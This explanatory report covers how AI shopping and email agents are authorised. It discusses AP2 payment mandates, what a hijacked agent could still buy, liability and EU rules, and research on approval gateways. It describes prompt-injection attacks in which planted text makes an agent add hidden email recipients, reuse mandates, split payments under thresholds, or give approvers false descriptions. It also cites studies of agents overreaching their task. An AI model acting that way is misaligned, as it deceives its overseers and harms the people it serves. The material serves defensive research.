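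According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts both mandates but can't sign them for the buyer. A separate screen, the "trusted surface", shows the buyer the mandates, obtains approval and then signs. This screen can't use a language model. It might belong to a bank's app or a digital wallet, or be an ordinary part of the shopping agent's own app.

The signature can come from the buyer's key or from that of the company providing the agent. If the company's key is used, merchants and banks have to trust the company to have shown the buyer the right information. An intruder who obtained the company's key might be able to forge mandates for many buyers.

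When the buyer is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The trusted surface shows the buyer the basket and the payment. The buyer approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
3. The buyer's wallet, or whichever service holds the card details, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
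4. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket, and its payment processor checks that the token does too. The payment then goes through.

This covers more than dynamic linking does, because changing the goods changes the hash even if the price and the merchant stay the same.

A buyer who will be away approves a set of limits in advance, which AP2 calls an open mandate. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs a closed mandate for that basket with its own key and presents both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits. If one of them can't tell whether it does, it can ask the buyer to return and approve the purchase directly.

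The buyer approves a range of purchases, and the agent chooses among them. It can make any purchase within the limits without further human approval.

### What a captured agent could still buy

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example mandate with a 200-dollar cap, one permitted merchant and an expiry time one hour away. The matching checkout mandate permits one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. The agent signs a payment of 199 dollars thirteen seconds after the buyer approves.

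The table shows what would happen if an attacker captured this agent during the hour. The last column assumes the buyer set the cap, the merchant and the expiry time but didn't specify an item.

| What the attacker tries | With the item specified | With no item specified |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the sneakers for 210 dollars | Refused | Refused |
| Buy from the attacker's own shop | Refused | Refused |
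| Buy anything after the hour is up | Refused | Refused |
| Buy a 200-dollar gift card from the permitted merchant | Refused | Accepted |
| Send the sneakers to the attacker's address | Accepted, unless the merchant checks addresses | Accepted, unless the merchant checks addresses |
| Use the mandate a second time | Depends on the payment companies | Depends on the payment companies |

AP2 has no standard limit on the delivery address, so a thief can have the goods sent to another address even when every check succeeds. Developers can define new kinds of limit, and this one seems worth adding.

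Repeated use is a bigger gap. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate again unless the earlier purchase was rejected, but a captured agent may ignore that. Wallets, card networks and payment processors "may" refuse a second use, which means they don't have to. The most a thief can spend is therefore

cap × number of purchases accepted

With ten accepted purchases, the 200-dollar mandate costs the buyer up to 2,000 dollars.

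AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each purchase before the agent's key signs it. This would stop an attacker who plants instructions, but not one who can use the key directly. The check is safer in the wallet, because the wallet must receive a payment mandate before it issues a token. AP2 also has an optional budget for repeated purchases, which requires someone to keep a running total, so a wallet that supports budgets already needs most of the code for this check.

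### Adoption so far

More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and Revolut, supported the launch of AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. PayPal wants to let its merchants accept payments from agents through AP2. But *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payment security, found no widely adopted implementation as of early 2026 and concluded that current protocols leave gaps in authorization.

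Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, whose working groups are continuing to develop it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard that connects shopping agents to merchants, includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension, which works only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it.

Agents are already spending money. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July and that purchases through Meta's Muse agent average over 200 dollars. It is unclear from these reports how many purchases used signed mandates, but the high average suggests that the EU's 30-euro exemption would cover few of them.

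### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

No rule yet settles this question for AI agents. AP2's mandates and receipts can prove what the buyer approved and what each company received, but the specification leaves it to others to resolve disputes.

Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank generally has to refund a payment the customer didn't authorize. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that skips approval therefore takes on much of the risk, which gives it a reason to limit what an agent can pay without approval.

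If a hijacked agent buys something outside the mandate's limits and the payment still goes through, one of the companies failed to make a check that AP2 requires. The buyer has a signed record of the limits and a strong case for a refund.

A purchase within the limits is a much harder case. If the captured agent buys the gift card under the mandate that specified no item, the bank can argue that the buyer signed a mandate for up to 200 dollars at that shop. The buyer can reply that they wanted sneakers and never agreed to a gift card, but the signed mandate, which is supposed to protect the buyer, is the bank's best evidence. Broad mandates are risky for buyers until a court or regulator decides how to treat such cases.

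EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants and card issuers to find out what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a regulatory framework covering delegated authority and accountability, as PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October.

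### The EU's new payment regulation

The EU is replacing much of the 2015 directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to vote, so the text was not yet law. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting it unchanged.

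For agents, much depends on how the Council's text treats merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as monthly subscription charges. These can skip strong customer authentication because the customer plays no part in the individual payment. Companies might like to classify agent purchases as MITs. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the Council's text rules this out because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The agreement must also be between the customer and the merchant, while the customer usually gives an agent's mandate to the agent.

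A customer could still give a standing mandate directly to a merchant, and would normally authenticate when setting it up online. The technical standard for authenticating online card payments has a label that a company could put on an agent's purchase, but Berryman points out that the label only records how the requester describes the payment. The business purpose that Auth0 asks agents to state has the same weakness.

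Berryman's reading seems right on the wording he cites, and it is a problem for AP2's open mandates. Dynamic linking requires an exact amount and payee, and a buyer who approves "up to 200 dollars" hasn't given an exact amount. The current rules let a cardholder approve an exact sum for the bank to block, as hotels often request, and a price cap resembles this. But the payee still has to be fixed, so this option wouldn't help an agent looking for the cheapest of several shops.

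### Buying when the price drops

Broad mandates are easiest to justify when the buyer can't predict the timing of a purchase. AP2's documentation gives the examples of buying shoes when the price falls below 100 dollars and buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars, as soon as they go on sale. Tickets may sell out before the buyer can respond to a prompt. Buyers may also review one request with a few clear limits more carefully than a long series of prompts.

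For a single buyer, the expected saving from a broad mandate can exceed the expected loss. Suppose the shoes cost 140 dollars now and have a one in four chance of dropping below 100 within a month. The expected saving is at least 10 dollars. If the agent's chance of capture is 2% a year, as for the mail assistant, it is about 0.17% for the month. If the mandate is capped at 100 dollars and works only once, the expected loss is about 17 cents.

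The risk looks greater for the company that provides the agent. If planted text works on one buyer's agent, an attacker can probably use it on others. If a million buyers each have an open mandate capped at 100 dollars, up to 100 million dollars is exposed at once. The provider or the card networks would need to detect a sudden wave of similar purchases and suspend the mandates.

Waiting for a price to drop also weakens the expiry limit. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, but here the agent may need weeks. In the concert example, "near the main stage" also isn't one of AP2's standard limits. Unless the buyer lists acceptable tickets in advance, the model decides which seats qualify, and a dishonest seller could plant text to influence it. The buyer could then lose the full 1,000 dollars on bad seats without the agent breaking any limit.

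A buyer can leave the timing open and still restrict everything else. For the shoes, the mandate can specify the exact model, a few known shops and a maximum price, and the wallet can block a second use of the mandate. If the purchase can wait an hour, the agent can alert the buyer when the price falls and let them approve the final basket.

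## An approval gateway that signs the exact action

Dynamic linking ties an approval to an amount and a payee, but many agent actions have neither. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends the idea to any tool call. Under its two-part test, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has captured the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

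Many approvals fail this test. If an agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" in a chat and accepts a "yes" from the same chat, anyone who can write there can answer. Sending the question to the owner's phone prevents this, but if the agent writes the question, the owner may approve a false description. A one-time code doesn't refer to any particular action, so a captured agent can request it for one action and use it for another. Some deployed systems also let the action change after approval.

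Whether an approval passes the test depends on where it comes from, however strong the method is. A passkey, for example, is normally strong protection. It is a private key that a device stores and uses only after its owner unlocks it, for instance with a fingerprint. But a passkey on the agent's own computer doesn't count as independent, because an attacker who controls that computer may be able to use it.

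### Seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues break the test down into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't give, copy or alter the approval through anything it can reach |
| Binding | The approval covers every detail of one action, and only that action runs |
| Single use | The approval expires, and it works once |
| Trusted display | Trusted code builds the display from the action itself, different actions look different, and a label marks any text from the agent |
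| Verifiable record | An outsider can check that the owner's device signed for this action |
| Limited standing permission | If the owner also allows similar actions, every detail stays fixed except those the owner left open within limits |
| Resistance to repeated requests | The agent can't get approval by asking again and again |

An approval with all seven properties can still go wrong, because a person can approve a harmful action that the display describes accurately.

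### One email through the gateway

To test these properties, the researchers built a gateway called Agent Step-Up. Like a credential broker, it runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials, so the agent can't reach the mail server directly. Suppose the owner asks the agent to email a report to boss@example.test:

1. The agent sends the gateway the proposed call, with the recipient, subject and text. It can add an explanation.
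2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, with addresses in lower case and fields in a fixed order. It refuses any field that the email tool doesn't define, and leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the result and checks the owner's policy. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The owner opens the gateway's page on their phone, which displays a card built from the stored call.
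5. The owner approves, and the phone's passkey signs.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email. If the agent supplies different details this time, the gateway refuses.

Without the standard form, two programs could describe the same email with the fields in a different order and get different hashes.

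The passkey signs the value

c = H(h, id, n, g)

together with a fixed label that states its purpose. H is the hash function, h is the hash of the call, id is the reference number and n is a number used only once. The last term, g, is empty unless the owner also allows similar actions, in which case it is a hash of the limits on them. Changing one letter of the recipient's address changes h, so the signature no longer matches. Passkeys already sign a value that a website chooses at each login, so this works with existing phones. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes the same method for signing both broad mandates and single actions.

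Kodathala and colleagues simulated four ways to misuse an approval the owner had already given, such as replacing its details or using it twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but none succeeded against the gateway. As with scoped credentials, the gateway's result is unsurprising. AP2's mandates and a Microsoft toolkit already bind approvals in a similar way, and the researchers don't claim to have invented the method.

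They also gave a computer-checked proof that the binding holds for any number of sessions, under three assumptions:

- The owner decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register their first passkey.
- The page on the phone displays the same call that it asks the passkey to sign.

The protection fails if any of these is false. For example, a captured agent that registered its own passkey first could approve all its own actions. The gateway therefore requires a one-time token to register the first passkey, and the owner receives that token by a route the agent can't reach.

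### A hidden copy

Suppose the captured agent adds a blind copy to collector@example.test and describes the rest of the email truthfully. Kodathala and colleagues gave this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. When the models saw only the agent's description, all 15 approved, because it matched what the user had asked for. They all refused when shown the gateway's card, which named both recipients in its title.

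A card that named only the main recipient would have been accurate but would have hidden the attack. The gateway therefore puts every recipient, account, web address and file path in the card's title, whatever the agent called the field. It also flags first-time recipients and replaces invisible characters with visible markers.

A display modeled on a bank's payment screen leaves out too much for other actions. An email, for example, can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and a payment screen shows neither. In one simulation, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when the approver saw the full card.

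The card keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box at the bottom, marked as untrusted. An explanation can help when a request is unusual, but an attacker can write anything there. When a simulated approver believed the explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, the same as with the agent's description and no card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

By contrast, removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any language model. People may be easier to persuade, so it seems safer to leave the explanation off their cards until someone tests this. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code already works without Claude's explanations.

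### What the trusted card achieved

For the main test of false descriptions, the researchers used 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The approver was a program that compared what it was shown with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the program was shown the agent's description and 3% when it was shown the trusted card. The attacks that succeeded with the card used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

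The program never gets tired or skips a line, so 3% is a best case. The tests with language models are more realistic, because some products already use models as approvers. The 15 models came from nine companies, and each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests four times. The harmless requests were near misses, with something odd about them, such as a large amount that the user had in fact asked for.

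| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

The 30% is a poor measure of the models' judgment. They caught none of the hidden copies from the agent's description because it didn't mention them. But they caught 96% of the attacks that used look-alike letters in a web address, because the description repeated the address. A better model would still miss anything the agent left out.

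Most of the 16% came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers put placeholder text in many of the messages, and only the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the approver gave the placeholder as the reason. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss. The flaw does suggest that a more detailed card has a real drawback, because it gives the approver more to object to.

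### Accurate information and human approvers

The gateway study had no human participants. Other experiments suggest that people would catch far fewer attacks than the models did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
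|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gateway's card is closest to the version in the second row, where volunteers still approved more than 40% of unsafe requests. Each version had only 20 volunteers, so the differences are uncertain, and the final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance.

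Many of these requests would have looked harmless on the gateway's card too. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary. Binding the approval to this exact email doesn't help, because the harm comes from an earlier step. The interface in the table's last row deals with this by recording where each file's contents came from and showing this next to the approval button.

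Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those overreaching actions, even though each prompt described the action accurately.

Some of this was probably preference rather than carelessness. In that group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which people may well want, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. This is still a problem for a company that relies on approval to keep an agent within its task, because people approve extra actions that sound useful, and an attacker can choose such an action.

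### A second device

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. It gave the same results as the full gateway in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only the full gateway let the owner allow similar actions in future. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a card that the browser draws on the same machine. This card cut successful attacks from 78% to 0% across five models.

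The gateway tests could not show any benefit from the phone, because the attacker controlled the agent but never the software that displayed the approval card. A phone is useful against malware on the owner's computer, such as the Nx script, which could answer a prompt on the screen. It adds much less protection if the agent runs in a sandbox or on a remote server and can't reach the laptop that displays the card.

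Approval on a phone also doesn't help much if the agent's backend writes the message the user sees. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes phone approvals that companies can already buy. The backend can send details such as a payment of 50 dollars to a named company, and Auth0 displays them on the user's phone. After the user approves, the backend receives an access token. An attacker who controls the backend can send false details, so the user is protected only if the payment service checks the payment against the details the user approved.

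The gateway's owner can show the signature to a bank or an employer in a dispute. It proves that the owner's device signed for an action, but not what the owner saw. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a screen that displays a one-dollar invoice while the device signs a transfer of 82,000 dollars. Passkeys don't display what they sign, so an attacker who took over the gateway could deceive the owner in this way. For payments, the FIDO Alliance describes a web standard, W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), under which the browser displays the transaction and the passkey signs its details. This would remove the need to trust the website's display, but the standard was still a draft in July.

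### Repeated requests

A captured agent can keep asking for approval until the owner makes a mistake. The gateway merges identical requests and allows one pending request per session and three per user. It also limits each session to six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. In the test, the agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests per session to a simulated person who sometimes overlooked a wrong detail. At least one request got through in every session without the limits, and in 45% to 60% of sessions with them.

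As with repeated attempts against Claude Code's classifier, each chance adds to the risk. If the owner wrongly approves each request with probability m, and the agent gets k chances, then

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If m is 20%, an attack with 30 chances almost always succeeds (99.9%), and one with three chances succeeds 49% of the time. To reduce the risk to 5% with three chances, the owner would have to miss fewer than 2% of harmful requests. A lockout after the first refusal would reduce the risk to 20%, but an uncaptured agent that made one mistake would also stop work until the owner restarted it.

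Login systems have had the same problem for years. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple login request the first time they get one. Microsoft responded by making users type a number from the login screen into their phone and showing them the app and location. In live tests, the two measures together eliminated MFA fatigue attacks. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching* explains that users can't approve a login without seeing the login screen.

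Number matching would do little against a captured agent, because the owner started the session and can see its screen. It could help against a thief who uses a stolen token to open a separate session, since the owner wouldn't have that session's number.

### Which actions justify the cost

Approval on a phone takes time even when there is nothing to read. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) found that, among 2,559 people at a Californian university, approving a login on a phone took 7.8 seconds on average, and 4.35% of logins failed because the user didn't complete this step. Reading the exact details of a call took Hossain's volunteers 23 seconds, so half a minute per approval is a reasonable guess for the gateway.

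At that rate, the owner of the mail assistant in the earlier example would spend 8.3 hours a year approving 1,000 messages, which would cost about 333 euros at 40 euros an hour. To justify that cost, the approval gate would have to catch 34% of bad actions, up from 11% at ten seconds per message. Hossain's volunteers caught 57% when they had the exact details, but half the requests they saw were bad. Someone who sees one bad message in several thousand would probably catch a smaller share, as Anthropic's testers did.

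Requiring approval only for messages to new addresses costs much less. If 100 of the 1,000 messages go to new addresses, approving them takes 50 minutes and costs about 33 euros. That is easily worth it as a defense against an attacker who sends private data to their own address.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off for an approver who grows more careless with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. These figures depend on how quickly the researchers assumed the approver grows careless. Of the 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions the gateway no longer asked about, so asking less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the harmful actions.

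Yan's study also casts doubt on the idea that people read more carefully when they get fewer prompts. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

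Design guides recommend choosing which actions need approval based on their consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Cloudscape (2025), a set of design guidelines for web applications, recommends an extra confirmation for irreversible actions. By these standards, paying a new account or deleting a backup justifies spending half a minute approving it on a phone, while editing a file in version control doesn't.

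An agent can avoid an approval threshold by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In the gateway tests, an agent that split 500 dollars into ten payments of 50, each below the threshold, always succeeded when there was no limit on the total. It never succeeded when the gateway required a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

For repeated actions, the owner can tick a box to allow similar ones. The permission covers only the same recipient and has an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses. In simulations, an attacker tried to use such a permission for a new recipient. Adding the option cut the attacker's success from 20% to zero when the approver read the card, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one tap also approved later actions. The option is best suited to frequent, low-value actions, where a mistake would do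 little harm.

The card also has to show the approver what the action will do. It can show a payment completely in a few lines, but for a command that runs a script it may show only the script's name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command first, records its effects and keeps the result only if a model approves. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a check that compares the changes an action makes with those the approver agreed to. The check rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault tested. Both approaches suit changes that a system can hold back or undo, such as edits to files or a database. Neither can recall a sent email, so the approver has to see the full message and every recipient before it goes out.
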